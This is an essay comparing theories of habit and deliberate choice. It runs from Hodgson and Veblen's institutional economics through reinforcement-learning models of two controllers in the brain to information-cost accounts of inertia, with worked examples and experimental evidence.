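Hodgson argues that instinct came before habit, habit before belief and belief before reason, both in the evolution of the human species and in the development of each child. In *Instinct and Habit before Reason* (2005), he appeals to Darwin and Thomas Huxley, who held that complex capacities do not appear suddenly. Evolution builds on what already works, as upright walking built on the skeleton of a four-legged animal, so human beings kept their instincts and habits when they began to reason. Following Veblen, Hodgson argues that instinct was not enough because natural selection takes thousands of years to change it, which is too slow for a changing climate or a complicated society, while people can learn new habits within a lifetime.

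Habit may well have come before reason, as Hodgson argues, but that order does not settle what controls behaviour now. Humans walk upright even though their skeleton evolved from that of four-legged animals. Hodgson also says that the lower levels do not entirely determine the higher ones.

Within a single skill, conscious attention often comes before habit. Brette and colleagues quote the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon on learning to type. The student at first attends to each movement of her fingers, and types by habit only after practice. The capacity for habit may still be older than the capacity for reason, even though people acquire many habits by first paying attention.

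### Forty drivers on a ring road

Hodgson and Knudsen also built a simulation in which habit and deliberation contribute to the same decision. Forty drivers, half of them going each way, travel round a ring of 100 zones with two lanes. At each move a driver looks ten zones ahead and picks a lane. If two cars end up in the same lane of the same zone, both drivers die and new ones replace them. A driver goes left if this score is positive, and right otherwise:

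score = w₁s(2S − 1) + w₂o(2O − 1) + w₃a(R − L) + w₄gH.

S is the share of cars ahead travelling in her direction that are on the left, and O is the share of oncoming cars that are on their own left. R and L count the cars immediately ahead on her right and left. The three terms built from these quantities make up her deliberation about the traffic. H is her habit, which runs from −1 (always right) to 1 (always left). The personal sensitivities s, o, a and g stay fixed for her lifetime, and the weights w₁ to w₄ are the same for everyone.

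Each move on the left adds 1/(K + n) to the driver's habit, H, and each move on the right subtracts that amount, where n is the number of moves she has made. With K at 10, a new driver who keeps left reaches the maximum H in about 20 moves. If she switches sides after 200 moves, she needs roughly another 360 to bring H back to zero.

Hodgson and Knudsen measured how far the drivers settled on one side. A score of 0.5 means no convention, and a score near 1 means nearly everyone kept to the same side for nearly the whole run. Drivers sometimes went the opposite way to the one they intended, at a rate set in advance. Each figure is an average over 200 runs.

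| Chance of error at each move | No habit | Habit weight 0.5 | Habit weight 1 | Habit weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.971 |
| 1% | 0.592 | 0.843 | 0.946 | 0.962 |
| 2% | 0.577 | 0.778 | 0.902 | 0.944 |

They had tuned the other three weights to give the best possible result without habit, so the comparison did not favour habit. With no errors, raising habit's weight from zero to 1 also cut deaths from 0.83 to 0.11 per round of forty moves. When they replaced habit with a memory of the driver's last three positions, the benefit was generally smaller. They report that habit helped at every combination of weights they mapped, though elsewhere in the paper they mention settings where its effect was small or negative.

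The benefit depends on how far the drivers can see. In longer runs with a view of ten zones, habit raised the score from 0.56 to 0.88. With a view of 30 zones or more, the drivers scored at least 0.98 without habit, and adding it made no significant difference. Drivers who could not look ahead at all gained almost no agreement from habit and died far more often. Habit seems to work here as a rough record of traffic the driver can no longer see, so it is most useful to someone with some information but not enough.

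This is good evidence that agents with limited information can benefit from forming habits, but much weaker evidence that choice depends on habit. A new driver has no habit, so she makes her first choices almost entirely by looking at the traffic, using sensitivities that Hodgson and Knudsen compare to instincts. Her habit then forms from those choices, which is closer to Becker's order, with choice first, than to Hodgson's.

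The simulation does show how a social convention can change the people who follow it. As more drivers keep left, each spends more time on the left and becomes more disposed to stay there, which makes the convention harder to upset. A model with fixed dispositions would leave out this effect, which is a small-scale example of what James meant when he called habit the fly-wheel of society.

### Brain activity before a decision

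Hodgson also cites experiments that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet began publishing in the 1980s. Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and to use a clock to note when they first felt the urge. A slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, began roughly a third of a second before the reported urge. Hodgson infers that "we contrive reasons for actions already under way". Libet himself thought people could still veto the movement.

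Later researchers have questioned whether the build-up reflects a decision at all. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, start from the fact that brain activity fluctuates all the time. If a volunteer has no reason to move at one moment rather than another, she may move when a random fluctuation carries the activity over a threshold. Experimenters line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it, so they pick out stretches in which activity was rising. The average then looks like gradual preparation, even if the volunteer committed to moving only shortly before she did. Maoz and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, found the readiness potential before arbitrary choices, but it was largely absent when people were deciding which charity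 would receive real money.

Even on the older interpretation, Libet's results would not be evidence for habit over utility maximisation. The unconscious activity could be a comparison of expected utilities, and few economists claim that people maximise utility consciously. Flexing a wrist at a random moment is also not a habit in the sense of a learned response to a familiar setting.

### Which of the two needs explaining

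Hodgson writes that "choice is real, but it is caused", and he follows Dewey in thinking that conflicts between habits make choice inevitable. For example, health warnings may teach a drinker to think of alcohol as a dangerous drug. This new habit of thought conflicts with his old habit of drinking, and he has to choose. Becker could describe the same man as responding to news about future harm.

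Becker and Hodgson differ over where an explanation may stop. Becker starts from a utility function and uses it to explain repeated behaviour, while Hodgson wants to know where the utility function came from. He compares economists who leave out its origins to creationists who cannot explain the origins of God. But an economist can believe that preferences have causes and still take them as given when predicting cigarette sales, and Hodgson accepts that taking them as given is sometimes legitimate.

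Hodgson can explain a left turn by the commuter's old habit and a right turn by some other habit, so his view fits whatever she does unless someone identifies the competing habits and their strengths beforehand. In *Reclaiming Habit*, he complains that the axioms of rationality are so broad that economists have applied them to bacteria, and the same complaint applies to his own view.

Institutional economists in Veblen's tradition disagree about whether that tradition gives them a theory of choice. Murphey, quoted by Brette and colleagues, judged that Veblen explained behaviour by instincts and habits and gave human freedom no significant role. Brette and colleagues disagree, because Veblen also wrote that people reflect on their habits and called man "in an eminent sense an intelligent agent". Malcolm Rutherford argued that Veblen wanted to explain changes in institutions without relying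 on anyone's intentions. Hodgson rejects that reading but, as Costa and Caldas report, concedes that Veblen never fully explained where new institutions come from.

Costa and Caldas think the tradition has room for choice but needs a better theory of it, which they look for in Dewey. Economists accuse the tradition of treating people as robots, and Costa and Caldas reply that an agent who must always follow a maximising algorithm is more mechanical than one who can revise her ends. The reply is reasonable, but their description of choosing still seldom implies which option a person will take. Becker and Murphy's model implied that smokers would respond to a tax rise before it took effect, and the mothers in the birth records did. Dewey's account allows for this, because a smoker can imagine paying more, but it would also have allowed for smokers who didn't change their smoking.

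Simon, who had read James and Dewey, treated habit and decision as different kinds of behaviour. Habit was quick and automatic, while decision was a conscious search among alternatives. Brette and colleagues think this was a mistake and prefer Veblen's view that habits are already at work in every decision.

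## The case for two controllers, one that plans and one that repeats

Many neuroscientists would say that the commuter turned left on Monday and right on Tuesday because her brain has two ways of choosing. One relies on how rewarding left turns have been, and the other works out where each turn leads. Monday's turn was hard to explain with Becker's theory and Tuesday's with the pragmatists' theory, so a theory with two controllers is attractive. But like the pragmatists' theory, it fits either turn unless its defenders specify in advance what each controller computes and when each one acts.

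The mathematics of the two controllers comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. Model-free control chooses actions by their stored values, without a model of what they lead to. Model-based control works out the consequences of actions from a learned model of the environment. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan identified habit with model-free control and goal-directed action with model-based control. They linked habit to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, and planning to the prefrontal cortex and areas connected with it.

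### Stored values and planned values

Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. Temporal-difference learning, the best-known model-free method, keeps an estimate of Q and corrects it after every action. If the action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the reward prediction error is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action now available, and γ is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. The agent then moves its estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

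Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ,

where α is the learning rate. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of firing in the brain's dopamine neurons carry the signal δ.

Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then go to a tray to get food worth 1. All its stored values start at zero, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. The first successful trial raises the value of going to the tray to 0.1 but leaves the lever's value at zero, because the tray's value was still zero when the rat pressed. The second trial raises the lever's value to only 0.01. After ten trials the tray has a value of 0.65 and the lever 0.26.

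A planner stores different information. It learns T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in situation s leads to s′, and R, the current worth of each final outcome. It then calculates

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′),

summing over the possible next situations and repeating the calculation for each until it reaches final outcomes, where Q is simply R. A planner that took its first successful trial at face value would immediately give the lever a value of 1. It learns more from each trial, but it has to redo this calculation whenever it chooses.

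The two methods choose different actions when an outcome loses its value. Suppose the rat's stored value for the lever has reached 1, the food then becomes worthless, and another action is worth 0.5. The planner sets R to zero for the food, calculates a value of zero for the lever and switches at once. The stored value is still 1, and each unrewarded press multiplies it by 0.9. It is 0.53 after six presses and 0.478 after seven, so a model-free rat that always takes the higher-valued action presses seven more times before switching.

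With a learning rate of 0.3, two presses would be enough. A fast model-free learner could therefore look like a planner in a devaluation test that counts presses over several minutes. The first few presses are the most informative.

Daw and colleagues drew their main evidence for separate controllers from rats with brain damage. Healthy rats usually press a lever less for devalued food after moderate training, but keep pressing after very long training. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still press less after long training, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex keep pressing even after moderate training. So each controller seems able to control behaviour without the other.

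Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, are more cautious. A rat that keeps pressing a lever after damage to its prefrontal cortex may be confused, or unable to recall which food the lever brings, and neither problem would make its pressing a habit. They also offer another explanation for the rats with striatal damage. Habits are fast, so losing them may give a slower planner time to finish.

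### Trusting the less uncertain estimate

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever controller has the less uncertain value estimates. In their model, each controller keeps a probability distribution over the value of every action. The variance measures the uncertainty, and the brain adopts the mean of the distribution with the smaller variance. Uncertainty here is different from risk. A lever that delivers a reward half the time is risky, but once a controller has learned that the chance is exactly 50 per cent, no uncertainty about that chance remains.

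Both controllers' estimates start out uncertain and never become completely certain, because the task might change and make old experience irrelevant. The planner makes better use of limited experience, so its estimates are more certain early in training. But Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the planner's search through possible futures adds some noise, while retrieving a stored value adds none.

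Suppose that after long training the variance due to limited experience is 0.010 for the planner and 0.015 for the stored values, and that each step of search adds 0.004 to the planner's variance. Going to the tray is one step from the food, so the planner's total is 0.014 and it still controls that action. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, which raises the planner's total to 0.018, so the stored values control the press and it has become a habit.

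Rats show roughly this pattern, though Daw and colleagues describe the evidence about the tray as less persuasive. They also argue that rats trained with two actions and two different foods keep responding to devaluation because they have less experience of each action, which degrades the stored values more than the planner. The model reproduced all of these results in simulations, but only qualitatively, and it relied on the assumed noise to make the lever press habitual at all.

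The model also makes a prediction that other theories do not. In some experiments, rats cut back only if they have tasted the food since it became unpleasant. The usual explanation is that the planner needs this experience to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food reduces the planner's uncertainty, which makes it more likely to control behaviour. If they are right, rats without a working habit system should cut back even before tasting the food again, since the planner would already be in control.

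Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) point out a serious flaw in this rule in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. The brain can compare the two variances only after both controllers have finished, so the planner must complete its calculations even when the habitual controller is chosen. Habits would then save no time or effort, and practice would not make decisions faster.

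### Deciding whether planning is worth the time

Keramati and colleagues let the stored values determine whether to plan at all. An agent should plan only if the expected benefit of knowing an action's true value exceeds the reward it could have earned in the time that planning takes. Learning the true value helps only if it changes the choice, either because the favourite turns out to be worse than its closest rival or because some other action turns out to be better than the favourite. The rule is to plan when

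VPI(s, a) > R̄τ.

VPI, the value of perfect information, is the expected gain from such changes of mind under the stored distribution. R̄ is the agent's recent average reward per second, and τ is the time planning takes.

Suppose the lever is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.9, which gives it an average value of 0.6, while the alternative is certainly worth 0.5. If the agent learned that the lever was worth 0.9, it would still press it. If it learned that the lever was worth 0.3, it would switch and gain 0.2. The two cases are equally likely, so the value of perfect information is 0.1. If planning takes two seconds and the agent has been earning 0.02 a second, it forgoes 0.04 by planning, so planning is worthwhile. If it has been earning 0.06 a second, it would forgo 0.12 and should press the lever without planning. With practice, the range of possible values might narrow to between 0.55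 and 0.65. Planning would then have no value, because nothing the agent could learn about the lever would make it switch.

Keramati and colleagues simulated agents that had 40 or 240 training trials before the food became unpleasant. After 40 trials the agents were still planning, and they switched actions immediately. The agents given 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, and at first they kept pressing. As their average reward fell, they gave up less reward by taking time to plan. Their stored values for the two actions also moved closer together, which made information about those values more useful, and eventually they began to plan again.

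The rule also explains changes in decision time. Rats learning a maze often stop at a junction and look down each arm in turn, but they do this much less after plenty of practice. People learning to match responses to signals take longer when there are more options, but with enough training this difference disappears. The model reproduces both effects, although its decision time rises linearly with the number of options, while in experiments people's decision time rises logarithmically.

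The uncertainty rule and the value-of-information rule make different predictions about animals that can choose between two actions at any time.

| Situation after long training | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One rewarded action | Habitual | Habitual |
| Two actions, same outcome | Either, depending on the model's settings | Goal-directed |
| Two actions, different outcomes of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
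| Two actions, different outcomes of clearly unequal value | Goal-directed | Habitual |

By 2011, experiments had supported the predictions on which the two models agree, but Keramati and colleagues knew of no tests of the other two predictions. The case in the last row would be a good test of the models, because a rat that clearly prefers one food doesn't need to know exactly how much better it is.

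The weakest assumption in the value-of-information rule is that the planner always has perfect information. A complete beginner's stored values are very uncertain, so under the rule she should plan, even though she knows nothing she could plan with. Keramati and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule fails when someone receives verbal instructions, which inform the planner but leave the stored values unchanged. Monday's announcement about the move did not make the commuter's stored value of a left turn any less certain, so by this rule planning was not worth the time. People do make this kind of mistake, so here the flaw makes the rule a more accurate description of their behaviour.

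### Running on autopilot

The economists Peter Landry, Ryan Webb and Colin Camerer proposed a simpler rule, the neural autopilot, which depends on how well the agent has been predicting its rewards. *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits* (Camerer and Li, 2021) describes it as a two-process model in which familiar settings trigger a habit when the habit's reward is numerically reliable. For example, a shopper keeps a running average of how much she has enjoyed a product and tracks the size of her recent prediction errors, counting both good and bad surprises. If the errors are small enough, she repeats her last choice without comparing the alternatives.

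Suppose she expects her usual coffee to be worth 0.8, her average error is 0.4, and each new cup's error counts for half of the updated average. If every cup is exactly as good as she expects, the average error falls to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, she buys out of habit by the third cup. If the next cup is worth only 0.3, the error of 0.5 raises the average to 0.275, and she looks at the other brands again. A cup that was much better than expected would have the same effect.

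The autopilot rule explains both of the commuter's turns. She was still on autopilot on Monday because she had arrived at work as expected for six years. The empty car park that day surprised her enough that on Tuesday she planned instead.

Camerer and Li think the model's most interesting predictions are about how shoppers respond to changes in price and quality. For example, someone buying out of habit should ignore a small price cut by a rival brand but reconsider after a big change in the price or quality of her usual brand. Economists could look for this difference in sales records, so they wouldn't need an experiment that makes food unpleasant.

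Webb, Camerer and three colleagues applied the theory to purchases of canned tuna. Pakes (2023), in *Comment on: A Neuro-Autopilot Theory of Habit*, warns that repeat purchases of tuna, like those of milk and cigarettes, may come from taste or learning rather than habit. He notes that the model closely resembles rational inattention, a theory in which people pay attention only when something has changed enough to make it worthwhile. He also finds it odd that a shopper who reconsiders because of a price change immediately knows the value of every product on the shelf, since the autopilot was meant to explain how shoppers avoid the effort of evaluating products.

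Evidence from social media supports a mixture of habit and reward learning, but not the autopilot theory's rule for switching between them. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* models the time between a user's posts as depending partly on rewards and partly on the user's past timing. Frequent posters gave more weight to habit, and a longer stretch of their past timing helped predict when they would post next. These results don't show whether steady rewards had made their posting habitual, as the theory claims.

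### Habits as sequences of actions

In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) argue that a planner is always in charge, rather than competing with a second controller for each action. The planner can choose whole sequences of actions as well as single ones. With practice, several actions combine into a unit, and once the planner has chosen that unit, the actions follow one another without a fresh decision at each step. Dezfouli and Balleine identify habits with these sequences.

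On this view, the commuter made a sensible decision on Monday to drive to work, and the left turn was part of her usual sequence of actions for doing so. She carried out the sequence without checking where the turn would lead. This explanation is incomplete, because a planner that had taken account of the move should not have chosen the old sequence.

Dezfouli and Balleine tested their theory with a task in which fifteen people made two choices on each of 270 trials. Each person first pressed a left or a right key, which brought up one of two slot machines. One key led to the first machine 70 per cent of the time and to the second otherwise, and the other key did the reverse. The person then pressed left or right again to play the machine. Each key on each machine paid out with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2, and these probabilities changed at random during the session.

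Earlier researchers had used the first choice in a similar task to separate planning from model-free control. Suppose someone presses left, gets the machine that left rarely brings up, and wins. Model-free control makes her more likely to press left again, because pressing left was followed by a reward. A planner would be more likely to press right, because right brings up that machine more often. Dezfouli and Balleine's volunteers showed a mixture of these tendencies. Two competing controllers would produce this mixture, but so would a planner that sometimes repeats a whole winning sequence, such as left and then right.

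The second choice can distinguish the two theories. Suppose a person wins by pressing left and then right, then presses left on the next trial but gets the other machine. The stored value of pressing right on the first machine doesn't apply to this one, so she has no particular reason to press right again if her choices come from competing controllers, but she should press right anyway if she is repeating a sequence.

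People tended to repeat the second press on the other machine, but only when they had won on the previous trial and had repeated its first press. Winning alone had no significant effect, so they were not assuming that a key that paid on one machine would pay on the other. They were also quicker when they repeated the second press after a win, as they would be if they had decided on it before the machine appeared. Dezfouli and Balleine compared the two families of models using Bayesian methods and were about 99 per cent confident in the family with sequences.

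The study was small, and both families of models failed to match some details of people's choices. Its task also made sequences unusually easy to form, because the same two keys worked at both stages. In the original task, people chose between symbols that switched sides, so they could not learn a fixed pair of key presses. Schad, Jünger and colleagues (2014), in *Processing speed enhances model-based over model-free reinforcement learning*, also used symbols and still found signs of both model-free control and planning. Dezfouli and Balleine can account for this if choosing a symbol counts as an action, but that stretches their theory and makes it harder to test.

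Their results show that people can make choices that look model-free without using stored values, but they don't rule out that people sometimes use them. Morris and Cushman later devised a task that measures both processes at once, and Melnikoff and colleagues report that it showed both contribute.

Balleine and Dezfouli describe an experiment on rats that suggests habit and planning work together even more closely. The rats learned to alternate between two actions, with the first action and its food always coming before the second action and a different food. The experimenters then withheld food until the rats gave up both actions, and gave them some of the first food for free. The rats responded with the second action, which had always come next, rather than the action that had earned this food. They did so even if they no longer valued the first food. In a related experiment, making the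 food that an action earned less valuable reduced how vigorously the rats performed the action, though cues still prompted them to select it. A cue thus seems to select an action as a habit would, and the expected outcome then affects how hard the animal works at it.

### What sets the arbitration rule

Most defenders of two controllers regard habit and planning as separate processes that serve the same purpose. Daw and colleagues write that their two controllers are "pursuing identical rational ends", and contrast this with economic models in which an impulsive system interferes with a rational one. They think the brain has a second controller only because perfect planning is impossible. They therefore deny that habit and utility maximisation share a mechanism, but think a well-designed agent would have both.

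As with the commuter, the time that a habit saves can outweigh its mistakes. The model-free rat lost 3.5 units of reward by pressing the worthless lever seven times when each press could have earned 0.5 units elsewhere. If habit saved the rat two seconds of planning on each press, and the rat could earn 0.02 units a second, each habitual press saved time worth 0.04 units. After 88 presses, the time saved would have been worth more than the reward lost.

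This defence of habit depends on a good rule for choosing between the controllers, and the theory has trouble explaining where that rule comes from. An agent that worked out the best way to decide whether to plan would already be planning, and it would also have to decide whether that calculation was worth the time. This resembles Hodgson's regress, in which applying any rule requires a further rule. Keramati and colleagues stop the regress with a formula that quickly calculates the value of information from the stored values. They prove that their rule is approximately optimal, but the proof assumes that the planner has perfect information and always takes the same time. When those assumptions fail, the agent needs some other way to discover that its rule is bad.

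The autopilot rule needs less calculation, but it includes a threshold for how much error a shopper will tolerate, and the level of that threshold needs explaining. A Bayesian could average the two controllers' estimates, weighted by reliability, instead of choosing between them, but both controllers would then have to run every time.

The evidence doesn't yet show which rule brains use, if they use one. Schad and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of mental speed relied more on planning, provided they also had above-average working memory. This fits the value-of-information rule, since planning takes a fast thinker less time. It fits the uncertainty rule equally well if fast thinkers also make fewer errors when they plan. The study analysed only 27 people and did not manipulate their speed, so some other difference between them may explain the result.

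Keramati and colleagues suggest a more direct test. The experimenter gives a rat moderate training in finding food in one arm of a maze, then places it directly in that arm several times, with food appearing at random or not at all. This makes the planner's estimates less certain without changing the stored values of the rat's turns. The rat may then switch to habit if its brain compares uncertainties, but it should keep planning if its brain follows the value-of-information rule.

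Balleine and Dezfouli doubt that an arbiter exists. They wrote in 2019 that nobody knew whether one regulates the two systems, and they object that it would amount to a third controller. Their own theory doesn't need one to choose between habit and planning at every step, but it still needs a way to limit which sequences of actions the planner considers. Two keys allow four sequences of two presses but 1,024 sequences of ten, far too many for a planner to compare. Dezfouli and Balleine suggest that reward prediction errors determine which sequences become units. The planner can also interrupt a sequence that has become inappropriate, but only if it works out the right action before the old one happens, which the commuter, who was thinking about her meeting, did not do in time.

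## The case that habits save information costs

The commuter missed her turn on Monday because she was thinking about a meeting. Some economists and neuroscientists think people make such mistakes even when they maximise utility, because attention is costly. On this view, the commuter wants the best outcome, but any information about the day that affects what she does has a cost. If that cost is high enough, her best policy is to do what she usually does without checking whether today is different.

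This theory states in advance how the cost of attention depends on behaviour. That makes it more specific than adding a cost afterwards, which lets an economist explain almost any mistake.

### The price of a bit

Let P(s) be how often situation s occurs, π(a|s) the probability that the agent takes action a in that situation, and P(a) how often it takes that action overall. The mutual information between situations and actions is

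I(S;A) = Σ P(s) π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / P(a)],

summed over all situations and actions. This is the average divergence between what the agent does in a particular situation and what it does in general. It is zero for a driver who turns left every day. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, call it policy complexity.

Policy complexity doesn't measure how hard a decision is to work out. Gershman (2020), in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, gives the example of driving between two distant cities. The shortest route may take a lot of calculation to find, but if it stays on one motorway, the policy is simple.

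The agent chooses the policy that maximises

Σ P(s) π(a|s) Q(s, a) − λ I(S;A),

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward and λ is the price of a bit. At the best policy, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. So in any given situation,

Q(s, a) − λ log₂ [π(a|s) / P(a)]

must be the same for every action the agent sometimes takes. Rearranging gives

π(a|s) = P(a) × 2^(Q(s, a)/λ) / Z(s),

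where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability of an action is therefore proportional to its overall frequency times an exponential of its value, scaled by the price of information.

The factor P(a) produces repetition because an action that the agent often takes elsewhere starts with an advantage in every situation, even where another action has higher utility. Many learning models use the same formula without P(a), so their agents make random errors that don't favour familiar actions. With P(a), the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) derives a formal link between a similar information limit and active inference.

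### Ninety left turns in a hundred

Suppose turning left pays 1 on 90 per cent of days, turning right pays 1 on the rest, and the wrong turn pays nothing. A driver who always turns left earns 0.9 a day on average and uses no information. A driver who always makes the correct turn earns 1.0 a day and uses an average of 0.469 bits. She earns 0.1 more than the first driver, or about 0.213 for each bit she uses.

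The first bits are worth more than that. Suppose the driver is wrong on a fraction e of days and uses the least information needed to achieve that error rate. A little more information then earns her 1/log₂[(1 − e)/e] per bit. When she always turns left, e is 0.1 and the rate is 1/log₂ 9, or 0.315. The rate falls towards zero as her mistakes become rarer. Pure habit is therefore optimal at any price above 0.315 per bit. At any lower positive price, she should use some information, but never enough to be right every day.

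| Price per bit | Chance of turning right when right is correct | Bits used per day | Average reward before paying for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 0.30 | 11% | 0.032 | 0.910 |
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.146 | 0.941 |
| 0.20 | 72% | 0.273 | 0.970 |
| 0.10 | 99% | 0.458 | 0.999 |

At every price in the table, she turns left on more than 99 per cent of the days when left is correct, so nearly all her mistakes are left turns on unusual days. At a price of 0.25, a driver who followed the formula without P(a) would be wrong on one day in 17, whichever turn was correct. That driver would also earn 0.941, but she would use 0.280 bits, nearly twice as many, because her mistakes would not be concentrated on the unusual days.

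The commuter's case is different because her firm moved for good. After the move, right is correct every day, so the best policy is to turn right every time, which also uses no information. A driver who followed this policy would not have made Monday's mistake. The theory can explain the mistake only if she was still relying on frequencies from before the move. If those were 0.95 for left and 0.05 for right, and the price of information was 0.25, she would turn left with probability 0.54. The theory thus gives a reason to favour common actions, but how long an old habit lasts depends on how quickly the agent updates P(a), which the maximisation problem does not specify.

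### Evidence from key presses

To explain perseveration, the tendency to repeat actions whether or not they were rewarded, Gershman reanalysed two data sets. In one, 91 people learned which action earned a reward for each of three or six images. In the other, 1,000 people played an online game in which they reported which way leaves were either pointing or moving. They completed a median of 2,735 trials.

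Gershman estimated each person's policy complexity and calculated the highest average reward possible at that complexity. This predicted reward correlated with the actual reward at 0.91 in the first set and 0.96 in the second. These correlations are less impressive than they look because each situation had only one correct action, so a person could hardly earn a lot without letting the situation determine what she did.

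His other test is stronger. He raised P(a) to a power τ and estimated τ from people's choices. A value of zero would mean that frequency had no effect, while the theory requires a value of exactly 1. In the first set, 89 per cent of the estimates fell between 0.5 and 1.5, as did 96 per cent in the second, and a model with τ fixed at 1 did better than one in which τ could vary. However, he measured P(a) over only the last five trials, so the result concerns a tendency to repeat very recent actions, which may not work like a habit that took six years to form.

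Lai and Gershman tested the theory directly in experiments with 200 people recruited online, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one experiment, two of the images each had two keys that always earned a reward, and one of those keys also earned a reward for the third image. People preferred this shared key to the other key that always earned a reward, but the effect was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Their standard reinforcement-learning model and a model that added working memory both predicted no preference.

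The shared key also earned the most rewards overall, so people who sometimes confused the images would favour it even if they weren't saving information.

In another experiment, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made a mistake on a rare image, they tended to press the key that was correct for the common image, although the other wrong key was just as likely to be rewarded. This effect was smaller, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rare images.

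The third experiment cut the time allowed from two seconds to one. Of the three images, two shared a correct key and the third had its own. Under the tighter deadline, policy complexity and reward each fell by about half a standard deviation. People wrongly pressed the shared key more often, but not the less common key. Random errors from rushing would have increased both kinds of mistake. This is the best of the three results, because the researchers made information harder to use and the extra mistakes appeared where the theory predicted.

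Lai and Gershman also reanalysed an experiment on 40 people in which the number of images varied. The preference for common actions rose slightly, though not steadily, as people had more images to remember.

Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) studied whole sequences of actions in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*. Seventy people made four moves across a grid on each trial, trying to match a target score. The researchers marked one sequence as a default. It was among the best choices at the start of each block of trials, but in most blocks the target then moved away from it. A model that combined reward seeking with a count of how often the person had chosen each sequence explained people's choices best. The researchers relate this count to reducing policy complexity.

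Some of this repetition was deliberate. Afterwards, 22 people described a rule of using the default if its score was close enough to the target and otherwise searching for something better. The rule is a sensible way to save effort, but a person can adopt it on the first trial, without any learned disposition. Legler and colleagues did not claim to be testing how habits form.

### Inertia from costly attention

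Economists have derived similar formulas from the theory of rational inattention. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay consider someone who can study her options at a cost before picking one. Under her best strategy, her choice probabilities depend on both the true payoffs and her prior beliefs.

*Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2017) extends the theory to a person who chooses repeatedly while the situation changes. Her choices lean towards a default rule that doesn't depend on the current situation. In an earlier version of the paper, the default depends only on her past actions. Steiner and colleagues use the result to study why people favour the status quo and adjust late to shocks.

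For example, suppose the correct turn is the same as yesterday's on 90 per cent of days. If the driver knows yesterday's correct turn and cares only about today, the left-turn table still applies, with "the same as yesterday" in place of "left". At 0.25 per bit of information, she switches on only 44 per cent of the days when the correct turn changes. A driver who also cared about later days would have more reason to check, because what she learned today would also help her tomorrow.

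Her past actions guide her because they carry information about the road. She may have no learned disposition to repeat them, so this kind of inertia can exist without habit. If she learned for certain that yesterday's turn was irrelevant to today's, the inertia would disappear, but a habit could persist.

The theory also differs from one in which people like what they usually do. Steiner and colleagues show that their model fits choice data exactly as well as dynamic logit, a standard model of repeated choice, but predicts different behaviour when conditions change. In the left-turn example, with information priced at 0.25, an economist could reproduce the driver's choices by assuming that she enjoys left turns and gets an extra 1.09 from each one. Now suppose that roadworks make right the correct turn on half of all days. If she has a fixed taste for left turns, she will still turn right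 on only 44 per cent of those days. If she was saving information, her default will come to favour neither side, and she will then turn correctly on 94 per cent of both kinds of day.

That comparison could help show whether repeat purchases of milk and tuna reflect taste or habit. Sales records can't separate the two while conditions are stable, but they might if they cover the periods before and after a change in how often each product is the best buy.

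### A simple policy and a complex one

In the theories so far, a single policy carries a limited amount of information. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, propose an agent with two policies. They start from the rule that the best model of a dataset minimises L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data given the model. A very simple model leaves a lot of the data to describe, while a very complex one takes too many bits to describe itself.

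In their agent, the data are its own successful ways of behaving. A control policy π chooses the actions, and a default policy π₀ summarises what the control policy usually does. Training maximises

expected reward − λ [L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)].

The first cost keeps the default simple. The second measures how far the control policy diverges from the default, so overriding a strong habit raises this cost. Penalties for leaving a default policy are also common in machine learning, where this method originated.

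Both policies are neural networks of the same size with the same inputs. The only built-in difference is that noise in the default network makes it hard for that network to keep detailed information. In one simulation, the agent learned to travel to whichever of two goals a cue indicated, and one goal came up more often. The default network learned to ignore the cue. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network, the agent always went to the more common goal. Some patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex make a similar mistake and head for familiar places when told to go somewhere else.

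The same method reproduced several other findings:

- In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. They are slow when the word names a different colour, because reading is more practised. The agent was slow on the same trials, where its two policies disagreed most.
- People avoid tasks that often require them to override a practised response, and so did the agent.
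- Rats tend to repeat recent choices regardless of reward. The agent did too, but an agent trained only to maximise reward did not.
- After long training, rats are slow to stop pressing a lever when food starts to arrive whether they press or not. The agent also became slower with longer training, because its default had come to favour pressing. The effect was weaker without the default network.
- People sometimes choose between options by looking at a single feature. The agent did this when departing from its default was expensive, and weighed several features when it was cheap.

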